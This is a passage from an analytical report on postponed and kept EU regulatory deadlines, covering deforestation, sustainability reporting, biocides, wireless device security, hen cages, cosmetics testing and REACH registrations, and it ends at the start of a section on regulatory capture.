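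In early October 2024 the Commission proposed giving everyone another 12 months to comply with the Deforestation Regulation. Fastmarkets' *European Commission proposes to postpone EUDR implementation to December 2025* notes that a week earlier the rules were still expected to start as planned. The Commission explained that trading partners had reported problems with their preparations. It said that on its own side "all the implementation tools are technically ready" (EU Reporter, *Commission strengthens support for EU Deforestation Regulation implementation*, 2024).

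A year later one of those tools, the database, was the reason for the second delay. It had opened in December 2024, but during 2025 the Commission worked out that the database would have to handle far more traffic than planned. In September 2025 the Commission announced that it wanted another 12 months. The Jakarta Post's *EU eases deforestation law for smallholders but keeps 2025 start* (2025) reports that in October it instead proposed keeping the start date of 30 December 2025 but giving larger companies six months before full checks and enforcement.

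The Parliament and the Council preferred a postponement for everybody to an enforcement grace period, according to Linklaters' *EU Council and Parliament adopt their negotiating positions*. The start date moved to 30 December 2026, and to 30 June 2027 for most micro and small companies.

The first delay probably did not cause the second. If the rules had applied in December 2024, the database would presumably have run into trouble within weeks. But real traffic would also have exposed the problem sooner, whereas the Commission discovered it from projections during the extra year. The delay may have given the Commission time to fix the database without forcing it to look for the fault.

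The second amending law also changed the duties. The European Parliament's *Deforestation law* lists the main changes:

- Only the company that first puts a product on the EU market has to file a due diligence statement. Companies that buy from it and sell on no longer do.
- Small farmers and foresters file a simplified declaration once. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) adds that this applies only in countries it classifies as low-risk.
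- Books and other printed products are exempt, as the Parliament had asked.

The Commission had already reduced the compliance work in other ways. Its April 2025 guidance let companies cover many shipments with one statement a year. In May 2025 it classified more countries as low-risk than it had originally anticipated. It estimates that 51% of importers, instead of 20%, now face only half the standard cost.

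The amending law also required the Commission to review the regulation again by 30 April 2026, eight months before anyone had to comply with it, and this review could easily have led to a third delay. But in its report of 4 May 2026, the Commission concluded that further amendments to the basic law would not be appropriate, because companies needed a stable and predictable framework. It did propose changing the list of products, which it can do without a new law. The report mentions removing hides, leather and retreaded tyres. By July the removals also included conveyor belts, soybeans for sowing, and aircraft and car seats, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026). The Commission added soluble coffee, some palm oil products and frozen cattle tongues, but only from 30 December 2027.

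On 30 October 2026, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave 30 December 2026 as the date the law would start to apply. A last-minute change is possible, since the Official Journal published both earlier postponements on 23 December, a week before the rules would have applied. But the Commission had proposed both by late October, so a third delay would now need a faster procedure than either.

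### How much weaker the deforestation law is

The European Commission estimates that all the changes since 2023 reduce companies' running costs by about 75%, from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion a year. The estimate is based on guesses about paperwork and doesn't measure any change in the protection the law gives. The Commission multiplied the number of companies by an assumed average cost, such as €10,000 a year for an importer buying from a country that isn't low-risk. It then assumed that companies further down the chain now bear 5% of their original cost, and that small farmers and foresters save 95% because they will update their declaration only once every 20 years.

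A supermarket that sells chocolate would mostly have repeated checks that the cocoa importer had already made. Dropping these repeat checks removes a chance to catch a false statement, but matters much less than dropping the importer's own check would. Removing products from the law is a clearer loss. By the Commission's count, the changes to the product list reduce the number of importers covered from 352,000 to 275,000, and nobody will have to check whether the leather in a handbag comes from cleared land.

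The Commission estimates that the slimmed-down law brings environmental benefits worth €7 billion a year, mainly from avoiding 208,000 hectares of deforestation and 49 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. If that is roughly right, the original version would have cost companies about as much as its benefits were worth, so it was defensible to reduce the burden somewhat.

The same estimate gives an idea of the delays' effect. Two years at 208,000 hectares a year is 416,000 hectares, an area more than one and a half times the size of Luxembourg. This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that the law would have worked fully from the first day despite an inadequate database, and that nobody outside the EU would have bought the goods Europeans refused.

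The delay does less damage because the regulation's cut-off for clearing forest stayed at 31 December 2020 when the date of application moved. A rancher who cleared forest in 2025 could sell the beef to Europe during the delay but will lose that market once the rule applies. The AI Act's cut-off for grandfathering, by contrast, moved with the date of application.

### Companies that had already paid

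Many companies prepared for the deforestation rules even though the date might move, and some of them defended it.

On 2 October 2025, after the Commission had announced a second delay to the deforestation law, 26 companies and organisations, including Ferrero, Mars and Nestlé, wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall. They said they had invested "in good faith that the European legislative framework and timeline were reliable" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU*, 2025). They also said they were on track for full compliance by 31 December 2025, according to The Dairy Site's *Food giants urge EU to stick to deforestation law timeline*. They feared, correctly, that reopening the law would weaken it.

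Nestlé told Trellis that it had assessed 93.5% of its key ingredients as deforestation-free (*Europe’s anti-deforestation law is delayed again. Here’s what to expect in 2026*). It would have accepted a clearly defined grace period as a learning phase. The supermarket chain ALDI Nord supported the law's aims but still didn't know exactly how to record and pass on reference numbers, so it had built its procedures on assumptions.

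These statements fit Puller's model of companies that back a strict rule because it hurts their competitors. They also fit the simpler explanation that companies dislike paying for something that turns out to be unnecessary. Either way, the letter came from large companies with well-known brands, so it isn't evidence of how ready other companies were.

Forest 500, a yearly assessment of 500 companies with great influence on forests, covers a wider group. Global Canopy's *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action on deforestation* (2026) found that the number of companies with public evidence of tracing their supplies rose in 2025 for eight of nine commodities. That year, 45 of the 500 companies named the EU law as a reason for their tracing work. Another 168 had no commitment on deforestation, and 14 regressed.

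According to Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* (2026), the assessments ran from 19 May to 17 November 2025. The first delay was at least five months old by then, and news of the second broke partway through. So the first delay did not stop preparations, at least among these companies. It is unclear whether it slowed them, because no similar group of companies still faced the 2024 date. Global Canopy, which campaigns for the law, believes the true number is much higher than 45 because the count leaves out anything companies keep private. That may be true, but companies also have a reason to publish their good deeds and keep quiet about the rest.

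Governments prepared too. The European Commission cites the organisation Forest Trends, which counted more than 60 government programmes in at least 25 producer countries, with many programmes going further than the EU law requires. Ghana, for instance, has mapped thousands of cocoa farms. That work will survive a delay and probably even a repeal.

### Sustainability reporting: the cut came with the delay

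The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to publish information on matters such as emissions and working conditions. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires the largest companies to identify and address environmental damage and human rights abuses in their supply chains. Although neither is a product safety law, they show what the simplification campaign could do to a law whose main deadlines had not yet arrived.

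On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed two amending laws, one to postpone the deadlines and one to cut the requirements. Parliament and the Council adopted the first, nicknamed "stop-the-clock", in April. It gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years and delayed the due diligence rules by one year. Its stated purpose was to keep companies from spending money on duties that legislators were about to remove.

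The second law did not take effect until 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026).

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting: EU companies covered | Listed companies, and any company meeting two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
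| Reporting: rough number of companies | 50,000 | About a tenth as many |
| Due diligence: EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Due diligence: rough number of companies | 6,000 from the EU and 900 from outside | Probably 1,000 to 2,000 in all |

Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives the old reporting thresholds, and DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* gives the new due diligence thresholds. The numbers of companies before the cut come from the Commission. The numbers after the cut are only order-of-magnitude estimates, partly because no public register lists companies by both turnover and staff.

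The companies that stayed in scope also have less to do. They no longer have to adopt a plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy, which was one of the most disputed duties. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the consequences of deleting it. The EU also postponed the due diligence rules a second time. CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* reports that governments have another year to write the directive into national law. Companies now have to comply from July 2029, two years after the first of them would have started under the original law.

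This precedent weakens the case for preparing early for an EU rule. In the earlier worked example, a company would wait once it put the chance of a delay above 0.4. If nine in ten companies turn out to be exempt after a delay and pay nothing, the expected cost of waiting when the date moves falls from 85 to 8.5, and waiting makes sense once the chance of a delay is above about 0.1. A company with 600 employees that started preparing in 2024, as the law required, would have saved money by ignoring the law.

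### Biocides: a ten-year review in its third decade

Biocides, such as disinfectants, rat poison and wood preservatives, are products that kill or repel harmful organisms. A 1998 directive required authorities to review every active substance (the ingredient that kills or repels) already on the market. They had ten years, from May 2000 to May 2010.

In 2009 the EU extended the review to 2014. It moved the deadline again in 2013, to the end of 2024, and in 2024, to the end of 2030. The review was planned to take ten years and will have taken thirty if it ends on the current date.

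This deadline bound the authorities more than the companies. Companies had to submit data, which national experts then had to assess for each use of each substance. There were too few assessors, many files had gaps, and the EU added new tests during the process, such as those for substances that disrupt hormones. As with the notified bodies, extending the deadline did not shorten the queue. Each new date was in effect a forecast of when the work would end, and the forecasts were much too optimistic.

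Products containing substances still under review can stay on sale under national rules, and some countries check products far more thoroughly than others. Some of these substances will fail the review, as others already have, after people have used them at home and at work for decades. As with legacy medical devices, nobody can total the harm until the assessments are done.

The programme did protect people in another way. A substance could stay on the market only if a company committed to defending it, and no company did so for many old substances. Those had to leave the market in the 2000s, long before most of the reviews were done. Making the extension conditional removed products without any authority having to assess them.

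The regulation that replaced the biocides directive in 2012 made it harder to approve substances that cause cancer or disrupt hormones. Of the laws compared here, the biocides law has the worst record of repeated delay, but its content is among those that held up best. A law can become stricter while most of the products it covers are still waiting to be checked against it.

### Wireless devices: late standards, then an on-time start

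The official reason for postponing the AI Act most closely matches the one given for postponing a rule on the security of wireless devices that can connect to the internet, such as phones, smartwatches, baby monitors and connected toys. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, the Commission can decide which classes of products must meet certain requirements. It used Delegated Regulation 2022/30 to require that devices protect personal data, help to prevent fraud and do not harm networks. Manufacturers had until 1 August 2024 to comply.

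Those requirements are only a few lines long, so manufacturers needed harmonised standards to know what to build. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the same bodies that are writing the AI standards, to deliver by September 2023. The two bodies needed about nine more months, which would have left manufacturers roughly a month between the standards and the deadline. In July 2023 the Commission postponed the start by a year, to 1 August 2025. The Official Journal published the change that October, nine months before the original start date, whereas it published the AI Act's postponement only nine days before.

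The standards bodies published three standards, EN 18031-1 to 18031-3, in August 2024. Publication alone has no legal effect, and the Commission took another five months to check them. It cited them in the Official Journal, with restrictions, on 30 January 2025, six months before the postponed deadline.

The restrictions concerned parts of the standards that the Commission found too weak:

- The standards let some devices work without a password if the user chose not to set one. A device that uses this option gets no presumption of conformity.
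- For toys and childcare products, the standard on personal data did not make sure that parents could control access.
- For devices that handle money, the criteria for secure software updates were not enough on their own.

A manufacturer affected by one of these had to go to a notified body, even if it had followed the standard exactly. Other manufacturers could assess their products themselves. The standard was therefore incomplete as well as late, and companies learned only half a year before the rule applied which parts they could not rely on.

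The rule began to apply on 1 August 2025. The Commission neither postponed it again nor weakened the three requirements, and the restrictions even made compliance stricter than the standards bodies had intended. By the simplest measure, this is the outcome that defenders of the AI Act's postponement promise, since the missing standards arrived and the rule then applied.

How well manufacturers complied is harder to know, because nobody has published certificate counts like those for medical devices, and a manufacturer that assesses its own product doesn't have to tell anyone. The extra year also carried a risk, since cheap cameras and toys sold during that time may stay in people's homes for years with weak security.

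The comparison with the AI Act is also imperfect. The wireless device rules needed only three standards for a fairly well-understood technology, and many manufacturers already followed similar guidelines. Even so, the standards were not usable until six months after the original start date. If the Commission had kept that date, every manufacturer would have had to use a notified body or stop selling, with no clear benefit to anyone.

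### Did delay lead to the cuts?

The first delay helps cause the later cuts if reopening a law to change its dates leads legislators to change other parts too. A rule that nobody follows yet may also be easier to cut, because few companies have spent money on complying and nobody has felt its benefits. But a political shift could cause both the delay and the cuts, in which case the cuts would have happened even if the deadline had not been postponed.

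The sustainability laws are the best evidence that delays and cuts have a common cause. The Commission proposed both on the same day, so the delay cannot have led to the cuts. If anything, the planned cuts led to the delay. Legislators also cut requirements that had already taken effect on time. Large listed companies started reporting in 2025, as originally required, but legislators still exempted those with 1,000 employees or fewer.

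The timing of the cuts also suggests that delay alone does not lead to them. The amending laws that postponed deadlines for bank payments, medical devices, diagnostics, biocides and wireless devices were all passed before the heads of government called for simplification in November 2024, and they left the requirements almost unchanged. The laws that cut duties came after that call. The diesel limits are an exception, since the Commission loosened them in 2016.

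The votes also suggest a political shift. TerraDaily reports that the Parliament backed the second deforestation delay by 402 votes to 250, with the centre-right and the far right voting together. According to ESG Today's *EU Parliament Agrees to Delay, Review Supply Chain Deforestation Law*, a similar alliance had recently passed the cuts to the sustainability rules. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, blame those cuts on closed-door consultations with a narrow set of companies, which would be a different common cause. But the Parliament's majorities on the AI Act were much broader, so the centre-right and far-right alliance can't be the whole explanation there.

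Simplification does not explain every recent delay. On 19 November 2026, negotiators agreed to postpone some methane rules for importers of oil, gas and coal from January 2027 to January 2029. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) gives the energy market as the reason, while Euronews' *EU delays methane rules in latest retreat from Green Deal* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider retreat from climate policy. The deal is provisional and too recent to include in the comparison.

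The deforestation law is the best evidence for the other view. In November 2024, when the only proposal was to move the date, the Parliament voted to add a category of "no risk" countries with lighter duties. The Council refused, and the first delay changed only dates. A year later the law was reopened for amendment because of the database, and this time the Parliament got printed products removed and both institutions added the extra review. Neither change had much to do with computer capacity. If the rules had started in December 2024, their opponents would have needed a separate proposal from the Commission to get these changes, though in that political climate they might well have got one.

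The procedure may also help explain why the rules for wireless devices and biocides kept their content. The Commission moved the date for wireless devices, and the last two dates for biocides, by delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council can block but not amend, so neither could attach an exemption. But delegated acts are for technical matters, which attract less opposition, and the Commission adopted all of these before the political shift. With so few cases, the effect of the procedure can't be separated from that of the timing.

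On the whole, politics explains the EU's cuts to these laws better than the delays do. The delays mainly affected who benefited from the cuts, as with medical devices, because companies that had not yet complied had the most to save.

### The outcomes side by side

| Law | First postponement | Applied on the first new date? | Postponed again? | Content cut? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deforestation | 12 months | No | Yes, by 12 months; now due on 30 December 2026 | Yes |
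| Sustainability reporting, companies yet to start | 2 years | Not due yet | No | Yes, about nine in ten companies removed |
| Supply-chain due diligence | 1 year | No | Yes, by 1 year | Yes |
| Biocides review | 4 years | No | Yes, twice, by 16 years in all | No, stricter since 2012 |
| Wireless device security | 12 months | Yes | No | No |
| Medical devices | 12 months | Yes | Yes, through a longer transition period | Proposed in December 2025 |
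| Diagnostics | Up to 5 years of extra transition | No | Yes | Proposed in December 2025 |
| Bank payments | 6 months | Yes | No | No |
| Card payments | 15-month enforcement grace period | Yes, unevenly at first | No | No |
| Diesel cars | Looser road limit until 2021 | Yes, for the temporary part | No | Yes, a lasting 50% margin |
| Water quality | 6 years | No | Yes, as the directive allowed from the start | No |

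In six of the table's eleven cases, the deadline moved a second time, but this share is not a reliable estimate of how often that happens across EU laws. It depends on what counts as a case. Without biocides and water, where public authorities had most of the work to do, the share is four out of nine (44%). Without card payments, diesel and water, which are not postponements in the strict sense, it is five out of eight (63%). Even if the eleven were a random sample of EU laws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 23% and 83%. The sample is far from random, because the selection favours laws with an eventful history. Several cases also share a cause, such as the same parliamentary majority or the same shortage of assessors, so there are fewer than eleven independent cases.

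## EU deadlines that were kept

Every law compared so far had a postponed deadline, so judging whether postponement did damage also requires looking at laws whose deadlines were kept. The EU kept its final dates for ending the use of barren hen cages, ending sales of animal-tested cosmetics and registering chemicals, although some of the work was unfinished each time.

These three deadlines are well documented, unlike most deadlines that are met, partly because people doubted they would be met. They were therefore probably harder to meet than most.

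### Laying hens

In 1999 the EU decided to ban barren cages for laying hens from 1 January 2012. After that date, farmers who used cages had to give each hen at least 750 square centimetres and a nest or perch, according to Agence Europe's *Laying hens infringement procedures firming up*. Farmers could also keep hens in barns or let them range outdoors.

By December 2010 it was clear that many farmers would not finish in time. In a joint resolution from six political groups, the European Parliament nevertheless asked the Commission to keep the date. In April 2011 more than a third of the EU's hens were still in cages that were due to become illegal, according to eFeedLink's *Thirteen EU countries face possible cage ban charges* (2012). Spain asked for an extension until 2014, as the Irish MEP Bairbre de Brún noted in a parliamentary question (*Eggs from 'conventional cages'*, 2011).

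On 14 November 2011 the health commissioner, John Dalli, refused to give any country more time to implement the hen cage ban. He told agriculture ministers that countries that were not ready would face infringement proceedings, the legal action the Commission takes against governments that break EU law. A month earlier he had warned that lateness would undermine the investments of those who had already complied (WiredGov's *Commission urges Member States to implement ban on hen cages* (2011)). Ferrero and Nestlé later made a similar argument about the EU's deforestation rules, without success.

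In January 2012, around 46 million of the EU's 363 million hens, or 13%, were still in cages that the law now banned. Compassion in World Farming (2012), an animal welfare charity, attributes these figures to the Commission. Poultry World's *14 EU member states fail to meet hen welfare deadline* (2012) lists the countries that missed the deadline. Two weeks later, the Commission sent formal letters to 13 of them, all except Malta (European Commission, *Commission urges 13 Member States to implement ban on laying hen cages*, 2012).

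If the total number of hens stayed about the same, at least 75 million left barren cages in the nine months before the deadline. Farmers evidently left much of the work until the last year. A farmer with usable cages has good reason to keep them until the final day, so this doesn't prove they were hoping for a delay. Germany, Sweden and Austria had ended barren cages two years early, while other countries allowed them for as long as they could, according to *The egg market in Germany and the EU at Easter 2012* (2012).

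The last countries to remove their remaining cages were more than a year late. By April 2012 only one of the 13 countries, Romania, had taken adequate measures (Agence Europe's *Laying hens* (2012)). In June the Commission sent ten countries a reasoned opinion, its last formal warning before going to court (Agence Europe's *Reasoned opinions on laying hens sent to ten countries* (2012)). In 2013 it took Italy and Greece to the Court of Justice, which ruled against both the following year.

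The legal deadline did not change, but many farmers got extra time in practice. The Commission can sue a government but cannot close a farm, and suing takes months or years. For farmers in a country that was slow to enforce the rules, this was much like an enforcement grace period with no announced end. Farmers who had paid for new housing had to compete with eggs from illegal cages.

Spain's proposal to postpone the deadline would probably have been worse for the hens than keeping it. If no more farms had converted after April 2011, about 120 million hens would have spent two more years in barren cages. This is an upper limit, because many farmers had already started converting. With the deadline kept, 46 million hens stayed in barren cages for some months after it, and a smaller number for more than a year.

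### Cosmetics tested on animals

A 1993 law set 1998 as the start of a ban on selling cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals. The Commission moved the date to 2000 and then to 2002 because alternatives to animal testing were not ready. In 2003 lawmakers replaced the ban with one introduced in stages.

The EU banned animal tests on finished cosmetics in September 2004 and on ingredients in March 2009, according to the European Commission's (2013) impact assessment. A ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals also began in March 2009, to stop companies from moving the tests outside the EU. For tests of the most complex health effects, such as cancer, harm to reproduction and damage from repeated use, lawmakers set a later start date for the sales ban, 11 March 2013.

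Laboratories could already replace animal tests completely for some simpler effects, such as skin irritation (European Commission, 2011). Complex effects still required animal tests, even though the Commission had made about €238 million available for research on alternatives between 2007 and 2011, according to a European Parliament summary. In September 2011 the Commission reported that the missing methods would not be ready by 2013. It then considered whether to postpone the ban or exempt innovative ingredients with significant benefits, according to Premium Beauty News.

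It did neither. The responsible commissioner, Tonio Borg, told Parliament in November 2012 that full implementation was desirable partly because it would speed up the development of alternatives (Lexgo's *The ban on animal testing under the Cosmetics Regulation*). A Commission official, Sabine Lecrenier, admitted that the decision "was not an easy one to take" and would affect the supply of ingredients (Agence Europe's *EU to boost search for alternatives to animal testing*).

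Keeping the date disrupted the industry less than it might seem to have done, because companies could still rely on animal tests done before the cut-off dates (European Commission, 2013). Most products already on sale could therefore stay on the market. The ban mainly affected new ingredients whose safety nobody could demonstrate without animal tests. The law allows only safe cosmetics on the market, so companies had to leave those ingredients out, and the firm date did not expose shoppers to untested ingredients. It was unclear at first whether the ban also covered ingredients that companies had tested on animals for some other purpose, so it may have been narrower than it looked.

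According to a later European Commission report, the EU had granted no exemptions from the ban. It is hard to establish how many useful ingredients have been lost because of the ban, since companies don't have to report products they never developed. It is also unclear whether the firm date sped up the search for alternatives, as Borg hoped.

By 2003 cosmetics companies had good reason to expect another delay, but the 2013 deadline held. One postponement may make the next more likely, but earlier delays evidently don't rule out a firm deadline. The procedure may have helped. The Commission had made the first two postponements itself, but changing the 2013 date would have required a new law from the Parliament and the Council. Still, the full ban took effect fifteen years after its original date, too late to protect the animals used in the meantime.

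### Chemical registrations

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. To register, a company sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier describing the chemical's properties and how to use it safely. The law set three deadlines for chemicals already on the market, and the EU kept all of them. The first, in 2010, covered the largest quantities and some of the most dangerous substances, and the others, in 2013 and 2018, covered smaller quantities.

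| Deadline | Substances | Registrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | about 3,400 | about 20,000 |
| 2013 | about 3,000 | about 9,000 |
| 2018 | 11,114 | 33,363 |

The first two rows come from *2018 registration deadline* (Viñas, 2018) and the last from *Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018), both presentations by ECHA staff. The totals for the whole period are higher, at 21,551 substances and 88,319 registrations, presumably because companies also registered chemicals between the deadlines. Altogether, 13,620 companies took part, according to the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *21 551 chemicals on EU market now registered*.

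ECHA had expected more, preparing for up to 25,000 substances and 60,000 dossiers in 2018 alone. Over the whole programme, the number of dossiers came close to the forecast of 90,000, but the number of substances fell well short of the expected 30,000 (ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018)). Companies may have stopped selling some chemicals or ignored the law, or the forecast may have been too high. Braunschweiler pointed out that the number of substances was similar to that on the American market, which supports the last explanation.

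ECHA made exceptions for a few companies that could not finish on time. It received 672 requests for special treatment in the 2018 round and accepted 576, of which 562 came from companies still waiting for test data (ECHA, *REACH 2018 registration statistics*, 2018). Even if each request concerned a separate dossier, the exceptions would be less than 2% of registrations. Extending a deadline for a small group with a specific reason is much easier to contain than extending it for everyone.

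By September 2018 ECHA had granted registration numbers to 32,515 of the 33,363 dossiers. It rejected about 1%, and the rest still lacked information, according to the Food Packaging Forum. But a registration number is weak evidence of a good dossier, because ECHA first checks whether a dossier is complete and only later examines whether the contents of some dossiers are adequate. For example, a company can submit an argument that a test is unnecessary instead of a test result, and the argument may be poor.

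In later years ECHA found important safety information missing from most of the dossiers it examined closely. That rate doesn't apply to all dossiers, because ECHA often picked ones it suspected had gaps. But the problem was serious enough that in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers ECHA must examine from 5% to 20%.

Under REACH, companies could file weak dossiers on time and keep selling, so meeting the deadline did not always mean full compliance. Authorities could still use the registrations to learn which chemicals were on the market and who sold them. Medical device files, by contrast, are examined before the devices can be sold, so weak files create a visible backlog.

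### Do longer deadlines make governments more punctual?

Three kept deadlines are too few to isolate the effect of notice. Research on directives covers far more cases. Each government has to write a directive into national law by a set date, a step called transposition, and the time allowed varies between directives. The evidence is about ministries and parliaments rather than companies, but all of them have to decide when to start work that someone else has ordered.

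EU member states usually miss the deadline for transposing directives. Mastenbroek (2003) found that the Netherlands transposed almost 60% of directives late. Haverland and Romeijn (2007) found that five countries transposed social directives on time in 43% of cases, and Kaeding (2006), in *Determinants of Transposition Delay in the European Union*, put the figure for transport at 39%. Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner (2024), in *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union*, studied almost 1,000 directives across all member states from 1994 to 2022 and found that governments reported only 23% of new measures on time.

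These shares are not directly comparable. A country often needs several laws to implement a directive, and a researcher who counts only the first will find a higher share on time than one who counts them all. A government can also pass a law on time but report it to the Commission late.

Kaeding (2008), in *Lost in Translation or Full Steam Ahead*, directly tested the effect of deadline length. The sample was 67 transport directives and 367 national measures in nine countries from 1995 to 2004, with deadlines of up to three and a half years. Kaeding classified the measures as on time, less than six months late or at least six months late, and estimated how different factors affected the chances of each outcome.

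Longer deadlines were associated with fewer short delays, but their link with delays of more than six months was not statistically significant. Kaeding concluded that short delays depend on features of the directive and long ones on domestic politics, such as how many ministries and parties have to agree. That conclusion goes further than the result supports, because the estimated effect of a longer deadline was the same to two decimal places for short and long delays. The estimate for long delays was less certain, but that doesn't show that extra time doesn't help.

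The German record is also mixed. Paasch and Stecker (2021), in *When Europe hits the subnational authorities*, studied 1,950 German laws that transposed 846 directives between 1990 and 2018. Overall, more time to transpose was associated with less delay. For the 786 new national laws that they analysed separately, each extra year lowered the odds of lateness by an estimated 9%, but the margin of error ran from roughly 30% lower to 18% higher, so extra time may have either reduced or increased lateness.

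Haverland and colleagues (2011) studied 1,117 cases from five countries and found that differences in deadlines partly explain why some policy areas do worse than others. On balance, the studies suggest that longer deadlines help, though the benefit is not large or reliable.

The true benefit of longer deadlines may be larger than it appears, because lawmakers probably allow more time for difficult directives, which governments would be more likely to transpose late in any case. Haag and colleagues found that more complex directives had fewer measures reported on time, although they did not test deadline length. They cite an earlier study that used the time allowed as an indicator of a directive's complexity. If that is reasonable, comparing long deadlines with short ones partly means comparing hard directives with easy ones.

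One way around this is to compare how different countries handled the same directives. Austria, Finland and Sweden all joined the EU in 1995, and Koenig and Luetgert (2009) list how each dealt with the same 722 directives up to 2002.

| | Austria | Finland | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directives with at least one late measure, as a share of those with any reported measure | 45% | 24% | 13% |
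| The same, if directives with no reported measure also count as late | 56% | 33% | 29% |

These countries had almost all the same deadlines, yet Austria was late far more often. The length of notice cannot explain the gap, so it must come from how the governments work or how much they care about meeting deadlines. The study counts a measure as late only if the government adopted it in a later calendar year than the deadline, so the true shares of late measures are probably higher.

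Such findings can easily change with the countries and policy areas studied. Angelova, Dannwolf and Koenig (2012) reviewed research on compliance with EU law and found that most studies concern environmental and social policy. Few include the Scandinavian countries, which tend to comply, or the southern countries, which tend not to.

### Were the kept deadlines easier to meet?

The EU kept these dates in good part because the rules were easier to follow. A hen farmer could buy a legal cage, a cosmetics company could leave out an ingredient and a chemical company could send in a dossier. Unlike makers of medical devices and companies whose biocides were under review, none of them first had to wait for an outside expert to judge whether their work was good enough. The three kept deadlines therefore can't show that a firm date would have worked for devices or biocides.

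But unreadiness alone doesn't explain which dates moved. Dalli refused extra time for rehousing hens even though figures from April showed less than two thirds of the birds in legal housing. The Commission proposed extra time for bank payments when credit transfers were about as far along, though direct debits were well behind.

The immediate effect of keeping the deadline seems to have mattered more. Banks would have had to refuse payments from the first day, whereas egg production in illegal cages continued while the Commission wrote to governments. Cosmetics and wireless devices show the same contrast. Companies in both industries lacked technical methods they needed, but existing cosmetics could stay on sale with old test data, while makers of existing phones and baby monitors would have had to go to a notified body or stop selling them.

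The EU kept deadlines where doing so would not suddenly take many existing products or services away from people. This explanation fits the five cases but is only a hypothesis, because anyone who already knows which deadlines were postponed can find a difference between those and the ones that were kept. A fairer test would need similar laws, equally ready companies and a postponement made for some unrelated reason.

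The EU delayed the start of its medical device rules because of the pandemic but kept the start date for its diagnostics rules. Both laws later needed longer transition periods, so keeping the start date evidently didn't spare the diagnostics industry further delay. The comparison is not clean, though, because the EU had already extended the diagnostics transition a few months before those rules started, partly in response to the pandemic.

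### Notice, credibility and enforcement

The hen ban is also a small test of whether more notice would have helped. Farmers in the fifteen older member states had more than twelve years to prepare. Those in the ten countries that joined in 2004 had about eight years from accession, and those in Bulgaria and Romania had five.

| Notice | Countries in the group | Sent a formal letter in January 2012 | Sent a final warning in June 2012 |
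| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 12 years | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| About 8 years | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 years | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Bulgaria and Romania, which had the shortest notice, both missed the deadline, but neither was on the June list of countries given a final warning. All seven older member states on the first list were also on the June list, including France, Italy and the Netherlands. The sample is very small, and Bulgaria and Romania had known about the rule before they joined the EU. Even so, it is hard to argue that Belgian farmers were late in 2012 because twelve years was too short.

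The hen and cosmetics cases give more support to refusing an extension clearly and in public. Dalli ruled out more time seven weeks before the hen deadline, when it was too late for most unprepared farmers to build anything. An earlier refusal might have done more, although the Parliament's resolution had given farmers a year's warning that a delay was unlikely. Borg confirmed the cosmetics date only four months ahead. In both cases the firm date could affect companies' plans mainly if they had believed in it years earlier, and nobody recorded whether they did.

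A firm deadline also does little unless someone checks what companies have done. An inspector can see at once whether a hen is in an illegal cage, and the number of offending countries fell under the threat of court action. But judging whether a chemical dossier is adequate takes a toxicologist, and until 2020 the law required ECHA to examine only one dossier in twenty.

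## Lobbying records and the charge of regulatory capture

Industries often ask for more time, and the EU sometimes refuses. Online merchants wanted six more months before supervisors enforced the card security rule, and the Commission refused them twice. In July 2025 the heads of several dozen European companies asked for a two-year pause of the AI Act. The Commission refused, but proposed a delay four and a half months later. Campaigners against corporate lobbying call this kind of decision regulatory capture. Public records include much about what the companies wanted, but far less evidence of whether they caused the delay.

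### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to suit the companies it regulates, because those companies wanted this and acted to bring it about. It can happen in the text of a law or in how an authority applies it. Anyone who claims it has to do three things:

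1. Say what the public interest is in that case, in a form that evidence could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence that the industry gained, or that it had a motive, is not enough to prove regulatory capture. Almost any regulation benefits somebody. On motive, Carpenter and Moss give the example of a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son a few days earlier. The police should investigate the son, but a court could not convict him on the quarrel alone.

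Early research on capture was mostly about companies that used regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for the opposite problem, in which a safety rule starts late or loses content. They consider deregulation less likely to be capture when elected politicians decide on it than when an agency quietly stops enforcing a rule. This supports the AI Act's postponement, which the Parliament passed by a large majority. It doesn't rule out capture, because their definition also covers legislation, and the Commission, which voters do not elect directly, wrote the proposal.

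Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefit, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If lobbying added a few months to the AI Act's delay and the rules then applied in full, that would be weak capture at most.

### The letters of summer 2025

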